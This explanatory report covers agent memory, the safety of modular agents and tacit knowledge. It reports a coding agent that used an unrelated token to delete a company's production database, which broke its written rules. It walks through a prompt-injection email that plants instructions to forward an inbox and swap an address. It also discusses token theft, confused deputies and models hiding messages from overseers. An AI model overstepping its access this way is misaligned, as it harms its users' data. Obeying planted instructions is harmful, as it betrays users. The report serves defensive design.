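*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what summaries leave out during long tasks. One benchmark asked agents to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on or wrapping the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. An agent might still obey a missing rule by chance, but it no longer had a record of it.

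Compacting earlier mostly did not lower scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, did about as well when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens as at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on a test of reproducing research papers with the earliest compaction, and about 0.60 when the harness compacted at 260,000 tokens or later. The samples were small, with three papers, two programs and two runs of each setting.

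Salle and colleagues explain that the agents' progress stayed in files they could reread, while the rules existed only in the session. An agent can therefore score well on a benchmark despite losing rules that would matter to a user. In recorded sessions with real users, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. A harness could prevent much of this by keeping the original instructions word for word and summarising the rest. An instruction the user adds three hours later is harder to protect, because something has to recognise it as a lasting rule.

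### Keeping the original record

In Anthropic's hosted agent service, the model can request part of the session log, for example to reread what happened just before a particular action. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event, and this use of the log doesn't depend on how intelligent the model is.

But a complete record does not guarantee better work. Salle and colleagues tried a similar method, in which the harness saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. The two models with million-token windows scored about the same on the research papers with or without the file, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 with it. Much of what the agents needed was already in their project files, so the saved history could add little in this test.

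Recursive language models go further by keeping a long input out of the context window from the start. The process works like this:

1. The harness stores the input as a variable in a programming environment. It shows the model only the input's length, its opening words and how to access the rest.
2. The model writes code to examine or divide the input. The code can call a language model on each piece and save the answers in other variables.
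3. The harness returns only the beginning of any printed output, so the results don't fill the window.
4. The model writes more code until it has put its answer in a variable marked as final.

To find contradictory terms in 10,000 customer contracts, such a system might call a model once per contract to extract the terms into a list. Ordinary code could then compare all of the roughly 50 million pairs of contracts, far too many to compare by reading.

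Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested the method with GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the extra calls. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Method | Research questions, 6–11 million tokens | Questions needing nearly every line, 131,000 tokens | Questions needing nearly every pair of entries, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 (too long for the window) | 44 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
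| OpenCode agent, input in a file | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
| Recursive, up to three levels | 92 | 58 | 76 |

On the research questions, an ordinary coding agent with the text in a file did slightly better than the recursive method. The recursive method had a clear advantage on questions about pairs, where it could run a model inside a loop. The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction, because a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries to save money. The recursive method handles one long input rather than memory between sessions, so the harness would still have to save anything the agent needs later.

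### Notes that a model writes for itself

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) is about knowledge that an agent gains from experience and keeps between sessions. A Chinese account of its experiments, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), describes a task in which Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each question, Claude learned the correct answer and could write a note. The next question began in a new session, and only the folder of notes carried over.

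A Korean summary of the same work, 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), gives the average scores without and with notes. Opus 5's average rose from 0.564 to about 0.82, Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833, and Opus 5.5's from 0.655 to 0.838. The two newer models gained fewer points, but they started higher. If a perfect score is 1, notes closed about 60% of the gap to it for Opus 5 and 53% for each newer model. These results don't suggest that models will soon stop needing notes, although three closely related models on one task can't establish a trend.

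Newer models wrote better notes. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses, while Opus 5 usually recorded a rule, how it had confirmed it, and warnings about traps. Detailed instructions helped the weaker model but hurt the stronger ones. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes and test its guesses nearly doubled its score, but telling Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures removed most of the benefit of having notes.

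These results bear on Wheeler and Jeunen's claim that language models need a separate learner. In them, a model with a folder of text files formed hypotheses, tested them and reused the results. But the benchmark supplied the correct answer every time, which makes it a kind environment in Wheeler and Jeunen's sense. A shop trying to learn why a customer left gets no such answer.

Taking more notes does not necessarily help an agent. After about 10,000 steps in the video game Pokémon Red, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and earned one badge, the game's measure of progress, while Fable 5 had written nine files and earned four badges. Sonnet 3.7 recorded every battle and object, and its records kept going out of date. Fable 5 left out anything already visible on the screen and recorded its plans and the rules it had tested. Fable 5 is also a far stronger model, so better notes explain only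 part of the difference.

### Consolidating notes between sessions

A note can be wrong from the start, and the model may rely on it in later sessions. Anthropic addresses this with periodic consolidation, which it calls dreaming. A model compares its notes with the transcripts of past sessions, then corrects and reorganises them. In one run of the game, Claude had recorded a building on the wrong side of a mountain and kept falling back down the same ledge. Consolidation corrected the error, and Claude then crossed the mountain, which it never did in the run with the wrong note.

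Consolidation can also create new reference pages from a large collection of files. Over 128 sessions, Opus 5 agents turned about 350,000 internal company files into linked pages, like a small encyclopaedia. Anthropic then set 25 questions about the files. Answers met 53% of the marking criteria with search alone, 48% with the linked pages alone, and 61% with both. Using both also took about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone.

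An eight-point gain on 25 questions is encouraging but uncertain, and Anthropic sells the service. To build the pages, the agents also had to read files containing about 420 million tokens. If they read each file only once, the saving would make up for that reading only after 21,000 questions, though the better answers might justify it sooner.

The benefit depended on the kind of question. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required information from several documents, the linked pages scored 87% and search scored 73%. The pages gave no clear advantage when a single document usually held the answer. For one small collection, the agents' pages were 1.77 times as long as the originals.

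Consolidation can introduce errors. In one legal task, several agents wrote to a shared table of contract terms and overwrote one another's work. A brief based on that table contained only 41 of the 57 facts it needed. *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a set of notes on Anthropic's service, reports that all 57 survived after Claude studied the failure and gave each contract its own page. Claude revised the method on this same task, so the score probably overstates how well it works on others. The service writes consolidated notes to a new store and leaves the old one unchanged, so a developer can reject a bad revision.

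### Could the model keep learning instead?

Instead of storing experience outside the model, an agent can use it to update the model's weights. Sumers and colleagues include this option in CoALA and cite an agent that periodically trained a small language model on its own best attempts. They note that such training is slower and more expensive than writing text to memory.

Training a model on a new task can damage what it already knows, because the same weights serve many purposes. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose an old task needs a certain weight to be 1 and a new task needs it to be 3. Training only on the new task moves the weight to 3, which harms performance on the old task. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered before. If the penalty pulls as strongly as the new task, the weight settles at 2, which is wrong for both. Large networks can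 often avoid this conflict because a new task can use weights that old tasks hardly need. Wheeler and Jeunen accept that elastic weight consolidation reduced forgetting in Atari games, but say that nobody has shown how well it works when conditions keep changing and feedback is sparse.

Memory layers give a language model room for new facts by adding a large table of entries, and each piece of text activates only a few of them. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues updated only the entries that new facts activated unusually strongly. The model's score on a different set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when training changed all the weights and 71% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. An 11% drop is much smaller, but perhaps still too large for an agent that has to learn every day. If each batch of facts lowered the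 score by another 11%, about 31% of the original score would remain after ten batches.

Even if a model forgot nothing, its weights would be an awkward place to store the school's contract. If the contract is stored as text, an employee can edit a line when a term changes and see that the old term is gone, which isn't possible with weights. A provider that serves many companies from one set of weights would also have to keep one customer's facts from reaching another. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores with separate permissions and a log of which agent and session produced each entry. Businesses will probably want these controls however well models learn.

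Training is more established as a way to make models better at managing information outside their weights. OpenAI's training for compaction is one example, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that Cursor did the same with its Composer model. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained a small model on 1,000 examples of recursive processing, and its scores in the recursive harness rose by a median of 28% on tasks from other fields. In both compaction and recursive processing, the model learns a general skill, while the facts of a particular job stay outside its weights.

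### Does stored text give an agent a stable state?

Perrier and Bennett (2025) object in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that none of these stores makes an agent stable. A language model keeps no state between calls, whereas a conventional program has state, such as an account balance, that persists from one step to the next and doesn't change when a question about it is reworded. They consider memory "just another form of context" and CoALA a more intricate way to arrange it. The model may contradict its own records when it is run again or when the prompt is worded slightly differently.

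They are right that storing a fact doesn't ensure an agent will act on it. In Anthropic's database task, Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering in fewer than half of cases unless told to, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times in ten. The notes were stable, but the models didn't always use them. Better training has reduced that problem without removing it. Letting the weights change wouldn't remove it either, because the updated model's output would still be partly random and sensitive to wording.

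But some rules can be enforced outside the model. If an engineer writes the school's exception into the function that approves refunds, the function will apply the 90-day limit whatever the model writes, though the model might still name the wrong customer or never call the function. Like the formal checks on plans, this works only for rules that someone can state exactly.

Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that only an agent's performance matters. They accept that instability may matter little in low-risk uses, but argue that it could have considerable consequences when the stakes are high, and they want developers to measure it. A developer could do this by repeating runs and rewording requests, as in an ordinary reliability test, while keeping the agent's notes the same.

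### Storage needs and learning needs

Developers can often find out what an agent lacks by putting the missing information into the prompt and running the task again. If the agent now succeeds, it needed a better way to store information or to find what it had stored. If it still fails, it needs to learn how to do the task.

By this test, the school's contract, a user's rule that compaction dropped and the state of a job after a crash are all storage problems, which better models won't remove. Choosing what to write down, doubting an old note and knowing when to look something up are learned skills. Developers have improved these skills through training, and harness instructions that make up for missing skills are likely to become unnecessary, as context resets did.

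An agent can store some lessons as text, such as the rules Opus 5 worked out about its database. But when nobody, including the model, can put a lesson into words, training may be the only way to pass it on.

Agents therefore need storage outside the model, but the evidence does not show that they need a separate module for each kind of human memory. In the database task, a folder of files the model could read and edit removed more than half of the shortfall.

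## Does dividing an agent into parts make it safer?

Separate planners and memory stores might make agents easier to control, even if they don't make agents more capable. That would help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Inside a neural network, goals and plans exist only as patterns in a huge set of numbers, which nobody can yet read reliably. If an agent instead keeps its goals, plans and memories as text, people can inspect and correct them. If different components plan, judge and act, no single component needs both broad knowledge and the power to use it.

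### Three ways to divide the work

*Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (Herd, 2023) describes an agent that combines a central language model with scripts, tools and a store of past events. The scripts split the user's goal into subgoals, prompt the model to check whether it has achieved each one, and put the main goal back into the context window when the agent drifts off task. Today's agents have a similar design. Herd hoped this design would be safer because the system takes its goals in ordinary language and does much of its reasoning in ordinary language too. A user can tell it to avoid harm and accept correction, then read how it weighs those goals against the task. The scripts can also ask for human review when a plan might break the rules, although Herd thought it would be a mistake to leave that judgement entirely to the system.

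Eric Drexler's "open agency" model divides work by role, as an organisation does, rather than by mental ability. Several AI models propose plans, independent critics help to choose among them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline. Monitors then check the results and guide revisions. For a business trip, one model might suggest itineraries, others might check the costs and connections, and a booking agent with a spending limit would make the reservations. Drexler does not object to using a single agent to drive a car. He intends open agency for work such as building a factory or developing a drug, which already needs many skills and separate lines of accountability. The components need not be weak, since a model of any ability could fill any of the roles.

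The company Conjecture wanted to limit agents' abilities as well. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes building systems from simpler parts that reason in ways people can follow. It calls computation that works without anyone understanding why "Magic". Developers would use as little of it as possible and keep track of where they use it, so that they could predict what the system can do and keep its abilities within the human range. According to Conjecture's website, this means training language models for specific, predictable tasks and using them sparingly, instead of making one very general model the "brain". The 2023 proposal explains the aim but deliberately leaves out most technical details of the method.

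Each proposal could fail if the division exists only in the instructions. For example, the planner, generator and evaluator in Anthropic's application builder were the same model with different prompts. Such roles can improve the work, but a planner that has a command line and a password can still act, even if it was instructed only to plan.

### Limits that software enforces

Security engineers use a stricter method called privilege separation. Each component gets only the access its job requires, and software outside the model enforces the limit. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent system built this way. The model can only propose an action, and the program hosting it decides whether to carry it out, refuse or ask the user. The paper claims no formal guarantee of safety, and the host's rules may be badly chosen, but the model can't get past a rule just by ignoring its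 instructions.

Anthropic's hosted agent service applies the method to access tokens, strings of characters that let a program use an account. In the original design, the code that Claude wrote ran in the container that held the tokens. An attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment to get the tokens, and could then use them to start new sessions without restrictions.

The current design keeps the tokens out of the sandbox in two ways. For a code repository, the service uses the token to copy the repository into the sandbox and set up the connection, so Claude can then download and upload code without handling the token. For other tools, Claude sends its request to a proxy, a program that fetches the right credential from a secure vault and makes the call.

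Claude can't leak a token it never receives, or use it with a different service. But hiding a token doesn't reduce the actions it allows. If the proxy forwards every request and the token allows deleting a database, Claude can still request the deletion. Jin and colleagues list a related threat, the "confused deputy", in which a model uses a legitimate power for a person or purpose its user never intended. Preventing this requires limiting the requests as well as storing the tokens in a vault.

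### A malicious email in CaMeL

Attackers can try to create a confused deputy through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in text that an agent will read. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in the same stream, and it may follow instructions from either.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that an attacker can't add new actions under this design, but can still corrupt the data that a legitimate action uses. Their system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from.

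Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. An attacker could have planted two instructions in that email, one to forward the whole inbox to the attacker and one to give the attacker's address as Bob's.

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that gets the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
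2. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email to find the address. Suppose the attack fools it completely. It still can't forward the inbox, because it has no tools and the program has no such step. It can only return the attacker's address as Bob's.
4. The interpreter stores this address with a label recording that it came from the email.
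5. The program tries to send the reminder. A policy allows messages only to trusted recipients, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve the unfamiliar address.

Neither model had to recognise the attack. But the protection depends on the policy and on the user, who might approve the address without reading it. It also doesn't ensure that the data is true. If the user had asked for a summary of the email, the attacker could still have made the summary false.

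Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks with prompt injections. An agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84%. The difference depends on the model. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested several defences with five models and reports widely varying completion rates for CaMeL. CaMeL was also significantly slower than simpler defences in the tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026), and the programs it writes are typically longer than ordinary tool requests. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

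Some tasks don't suit this design. If a user says "do whatever Julia's email asks", the privileged model can't write the program without knowing the email's contents. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper's acknowledgement that its designs gain security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

### The PocketOS deletion

An agent can do serious damage even when no one is attacking it. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses.

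Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to the rest of Railway's programming interface, including the command to delete a volume. Railway didn't require confirmation, so a single request from the agent deleted the production data in nine seconds.

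Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main events but differs on two points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, some limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, leaving only a three-month-old copy. Railway kept separate disaster backups elsewhere, and it recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane confirming the recovery on 27 April. PocketOS's customers still spent a weekend without their recent bookings.

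Several boundaries could have changed the outcome.

| Boundary | Likely effect on 24 April |
|---|---|
| Written rules for the agent | Already in place, and the agent broke them |
| A token limited to staging | Railway would have refused to delete the production volume |
| A token limited to managing domains | Railway would have refused to delete any volume |
| Tokens kept where the agent couldn't read them | The agent would have had no token to use |
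| A 48-hour delay before deletion | PocketOS could have undone the deletion |
| CaMeL's tracking of untrusted data | Probably none, because no outsider had planted an instruction |

A token that could only manage domains would have suited the job best, but it's not clear that Railway offered one. The ordinary tokens Abdelwahab describes differ in how much of an account they cover, not in which operations they allow. A token for managing a live service's domains might have had to cover production, so it might still have been able to delete the volume. Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have protected the volume more reliably. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, and after the incident it extended the delay to deletions requested by programs.

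Dividing the agent into a planner and a critic might not have helped. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A planner that made the same guess could have proposed deleting what it thought was a staging volume. Deleting a staging volume is often harmless, so a critic would have caught the mistake only by looking up which environment the volume belonged to.

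### What readable plans reveal

The agent's "confession" fits the events, but it doesn't establish why the agent deleted the data. When Crane asked for a reason, the agent listed the rules it had broken. The model had only the text of the session to go on when it answered, much as another reader would have.

This is a problem for any proposal that relies on reading an agent's thoughts. Herd acknowledged that a model's written output might come to misrepresent the processing that produces it, and that training might encourage models to hide messages in their text. Herd also expected capable agents to produce far more text than people could read, so people would need other tools to find the dangerous parts.

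Text is a more trustworthy guide to an agent's actions when software carries it out literally. In CaMeL, the privileged model's program determines which tools can run, regardless of why the model wrote it. Drexler similarly argues that plans have to be clear enough for other components to act on, and that critics can reject a poorly explained plan. So people may be able to check what an agent will do even when they can't tell why.

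They still need to understand the consequences. The PocketOS agent's command was readable, but it identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, so a reader could not tell from it that the volume held a company's live bookings.

### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

A system can break a rule even if every component and every action passes its check. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that requires every incident ticket to be resolved or escalated before the work ends. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it has no natural way to express a rule about something that must happen later.

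*CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states, with a record of which tools have run and where each piece of data came from. A model checker then examines every path through those states to see whether any of them breaks the team's rules. For example, a rule might require someone's approval before a computer is isolated from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path, and the privileged model tries to repair the program.

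Like the external plan verifiers discussed earlier, *CaMeLoT* covers only the rules someone has written down. It can also reject safe programs, because its checker assumes a loop might run any number of times, including numbers that would never occur in practice.

Problems can also arise between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attacker who hides an instruction in a database so that one agent passes it to another. If the first agent's warning label isn't passed along with the text, the second may treat the instruction as a trusted message from another agent.

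Critics in an open agency can also fail together. Suppose three critics each miss 10% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of those plans. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, all three could miss as many as 10%. Drexler therefore asks for diverse and independent critics, but developers may find them hard to obtain if a few companies train most of the capable models on similar data.

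Another problem arises when one component does most of the hard thinking. A capable planner with the wrong goals could write plans that look good to weaker critics. Restricting the planner's access would still prevent it from acting directly, but people and agents who followed its plans would be acting on its behalf.

### More ability, and competition

Planning and memory can make an agent easier to inspect, but they also make it more capable. Herd expected this and listed faster progress towards dangerous AI as a possible downside of the approach. Herd's defence was that developers would build such agents anyway because they are useful, so safety researchers might as well take advantage of the design. Developers did build them, but it's less clear that their design choices made agents easier to control, since a harness can have excellent memory and still leave access tokens exposed in files.

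Permission checks are different because they add no ability to plan. They can still lead to more powerful agents indirectly, since a company that trusts its controls may give an agent more to do.

Competition is a bigger problem for proposals that restrict the model itself. Conjecture admitted that its path to general AI was slower, while most other developers were racing. It compared its position to that of Deep Blue, a chess computer that needed extensive specialised human work, and called the later AlphaZero more powerful and in some sense simpler. Sutton described this pattern in *The Bitter Lesson*. A company that builds understandable components by hand may lose customers to one that trains a larger network, unless regulation or liability changes the incentives.

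Enforced boundaries face the same pressure to a lesser degree. A bank could accept CaMeL's seven-point loss, but a company selling a general assistant might not. Convenience can also weaken boundaries. Abdelwahab writes that the easiest way to create a Railway token produced one with more access than the job needed. But accidents can create pressure for stronger controls, and Railway changed its deletion rules within days.

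### Do stronger models need boundaries less?

A better model should make fewer mistakes like the one at PocketOS, because it is more likely to check which system a volume belongs to before deleting it. So if an agent works only on files that its user can easily restore, a strict boundary may eventually cause more trouble than it prevents.

Making fewer mistakes per task may not be enough to prevent serious damage. A model that makes a tenth as many destructive errors per task will cause just as many accidents if its users give it ten times as many tasks with the same access. They may also trust it with more valuable systems. Accidents were still happening in September 2026, when *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

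An average success rate is even less reassuring against attackers, who can keep trying until something works. If a model resists 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model resists 99.9%, that chance falls to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. Willison therefore calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security and prefers protections that don't rely on another model spotting the attack.

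A weak boundary can also be less effective against a more capable agent. A less capable agent might have stopped when PocketOS's credential failed, but this one looked for another token and worked out how to use it. Anthropic kept even narrowly limited tokens out of the sandbox because of the same concern.

Strict designs may become more practical as models improve. CaMeL's privileged model has to write a complete program before it sees any of the data, which is hard for a weak model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the drop in completed tasks from using CaMeL will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

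## What is tacit knowledge, and can it be trained into a model?

Plan verifiers and permission policies can only apply rules that someone has stated, and much skilled work has no such rules. A senior programmer may look at a proposed change, sense that it will cause trouble in a year, and struggle to say why. If nobody can write that judgement down, it is hard to see how an agent could acquire it, and a person may have to keep supplying it.

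### Polanyi, Autor and Collins

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." People recognise a friend's face at once but can't list the features they rely on, and they drive through traffic without being able to state the rules they follow.

The economist David Autor named this "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014 and used it to explain which work resists automation. Programmers had to give conventional computers exact instructions, so computers took over much bookkeeping and data entry, which follow explicit rules, but far less of the work that needs judgement or common sense. Autor noted that computer scientists hoped to get around the paradox with machines that learn from human examples.

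In the 1980s, researchers built expert systems from hundreds or thousands of if-then rules drawn from interviews with experts. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) reports that these systems helped to diagnose diseases and recommend loans but had limited commercial success.

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that the term "tacit knowledge" covered several different things. His 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* distinguishes three, which Collins explains again in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*:

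- Relational tacit knowledge is unstated for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. People can put it into words, at least a bit at a time.
- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body, as in balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks that science can explain it in principle, even if the explanation doesn't help anyone to ride.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Collins sees no way to make it explicit "as far as we can foresee".

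A master baker's work, for example, requires some collective knowledge. Machines can do much of the work, but Collins argues that they can't judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people in a society accept.

The three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a learner, so they are easy to confuse. Collins's first published paper, in 1974, was about how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. He later concluded that much of the tacit knowledge they needed was relational, so someone could have written it down.

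*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) disputes Collins's account of somatic knowledge, which holds that people can't ride a bicycle by following rules because they can't calculate fast enough. The paper argues that if-then rules are unsuited to describing a skill, because they divide the world into separate cases while a skill connects many quantities that vary continuously. This doesn't refute Collins, since the equations that describe a bicycle are continuous too. But it suggests why training might succeed where interviews failed, since a neural network adjusts many continuous weights and doesn't need a list of cases.

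### The argument for keeping a person

The argument from tacit knowledge to human oversight goes like this:

1. Skilled work depends on tacit knowledge.
2. To train a model, developers need the relevant knowledge in text or in a form that lets them score the model's attempts.
3. Tacit knowledge is in neither form.
4. So a person has to supply it.

Skilled people depend on tacit knowledge, but the same work may be possible without it. Chess masters rely on intuition they can't fully explain, but search programs beat them without it. Similarly, an agent that can run a program a thousand times with different inputs may not need an experienced engineer's feeling for where the bugs are.

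The weakest part of the argument is the phrase "in text", because text can show what an expert knows without stating it. When a senior programmer rewrites part of a colleague's change before accepting it, the project's history keeps both versions, usually without a rule that explains the rewrite. Developers can train a model on such pairs. So either "in text" includes examples, and a lot of tacit knowledge is already in text, or it means "stated as a rule", and training doesn't need knowledge to be in text.

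Experts can also score work by standards that they can't define. For example, someone who can't say what makes a program's layout clear may still reliably pick the clearer of two layouts. But training may need many thousands of scores, and experts have little time.

Even if the first three steps were true, grading attempts during training might be enough, without anyone judging every piece of work.

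### Four kinds of missing knowledge

People use "tacit knowledge" for at least four things that an agent might lack, and each has a different remedy.

| What the agent lacks | Software example | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge nobody bothered to record | The tests fail unless someone first starts a local mail server, which everyone on the team knows | Data: a line in the project's notes |
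| Knowledge specific to one organisation | A misspelled field name must stay, because a large customer's software relies on it, as an old email explains | Access to the email or to someone who remembers |
| Skill that people cannot articulate | An engineer sees that a working design will be hard to change later | Practice on many examples, with feedback |
| Facts that do not exist until someone acts | Whether customers will understand a new checkout page | Time: release the page and see what happens |

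A team asked to write down everything an agent should know will leave some things out, because people don't notice what they take for granted. Watching the agent fail is often a better way to find this unrecorded knowledge. In the mail server example, the agent might work out the answer itself from the error message.

The misspelled field is different because the code may not show that it matters. A more capable model might be more likely to ask before correcting the spelling, but it couldn't deduce the customer's arrangement. It needs permission to read the email, and then a memory store for what it learns.

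Only the engineer's sense of a bad design fits Polanyi's description of tacit knowledge well. It can be learned through practice, but slowly, because a design's faults may take years to show. An experienced engineer can shorten the wait by grading designs now, if the grades are good predictions of those faults.

An experienced designer may guess better than an agent about the checkout page, but doesn't know the answer either. The company may still want a person to approve the release, because someone must take responsibility for it.

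### Learning from other people's examples

The main reply to the argument is that models learn from examples without anyone stating the rules. The best-known workplace evidence is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who already had it with those who did not yet. The assistant, based on one of OpenAI's GPT models, followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore.

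Workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced workers. Workers with two months of experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months who didn't. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

One would expect this pattern if the model had learned some of what good workers do and its suggestions had helped the rest do the same. Two other results support this explanation. Less skilled workers began to write more like highly skilled ones. And when software outages made the assistant unavailable, workers who had used it still did better than they had before it was introduced, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely.

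It is less clear how much of this was skill that nobody could put into words. The assistant also improved workers' English, and it helped most with fairly rare problems, where a worker might not have known the answer. An experienced colleague could have told them many of those answers. The small drop in quality among the best workers suggests that the model had not learned everything they knew. A person remained responsible for every conversation, so the study doesn't show that the model could have handled the work alone.

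*Generative AI in Action* (2026) found a similar pattern in a randomised experiment with customer-service workers on Alibaba's shopping platform. Customer ratings rose most for the workers who started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who started with the highest. Chats became shorter, but the AI assistant did not improve the study's objective measure of quality, which was based on whether customers had to try again. Customers may have liked the conversations more without getting better solutions.

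### Can a model explain what experts do?

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested Polanyi's claim more directly in a preregistered study of maths tutoring. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a pupil's mistake and turned the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 real tutoring conversations, each with one reply from a novice and one from an expert, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. They then gave different guides to groups of 85 to 99 people who had never tutored maths and asked them to respond to pupils' mistakes.

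On a ten-point scale, novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. The gap was 0.43 points with the guide from the interviews and close to zero with the guide GPT-4o wrote from the conversations. That improvement depended on the conversations, since the gap was 0.48 points when GPT-4o wrote a guide without seeing them, no better than with the interview guide.

So GPT-4o found something useful in the experts' behaviour that the interviews had not brought out. But about four-fifths of its guide's advantage over the interview guide came from how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's guide included instructions to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, while the interview guide listed encouragement as only one of ten possible strategies. The experts could evidently describe this skill but hadn't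 emphasised it much, so it is closer to Collins's relational knowledge than to a skill that can't be described.

GPT-4o also did most of the scoring. Other models gave similar results, but they may share its bias toward warm phrases. When GPT-4o wrote replies using its own guide, it scored those replies higher than the experts'. The guide may have captured more than the experts managed to show in a single message, or the scale may give too much credit for a friendly tone.

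### Training on experts' rubrics

A guide changes only what the model or a novice reads. To change the model's weights, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. This is easiest when a program can score the attempts, for instance by running tests on code. For work that no program can check, experts can write a rubric that lists the criteria and how much each one counts. Another language model can then use the rubric to score each attempt.

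In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the basic formula. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the attempt meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k).

Suppose a senior engineer writes a rubric for reviewing code, using the weights that Gunjal and colleagues chose. Finding the serious bug is essential (1.0), avoiding unrelated complaints is a pitfall criterion (0.9), suggesting a test is important (0.7) and being brief is optional (0.3). A long review that finds the bug and avoids unrelated complaints, but suggests no test, scores 1.9 out of 2.9. A brief review that misses the bug but meets the other criteria gets the same score. The engineer would not rate those reviews equally, so the weights don't capture a judgement that the engineer makes easily. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and got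 better results overall by showing the judge model the whole rubric and asking for a single score.

They also compared several ways of training a small model to answer medical questions. They scored the answers with HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| One mark from a judge model, no rubric | 23.9% |
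| One mark from a judge model that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

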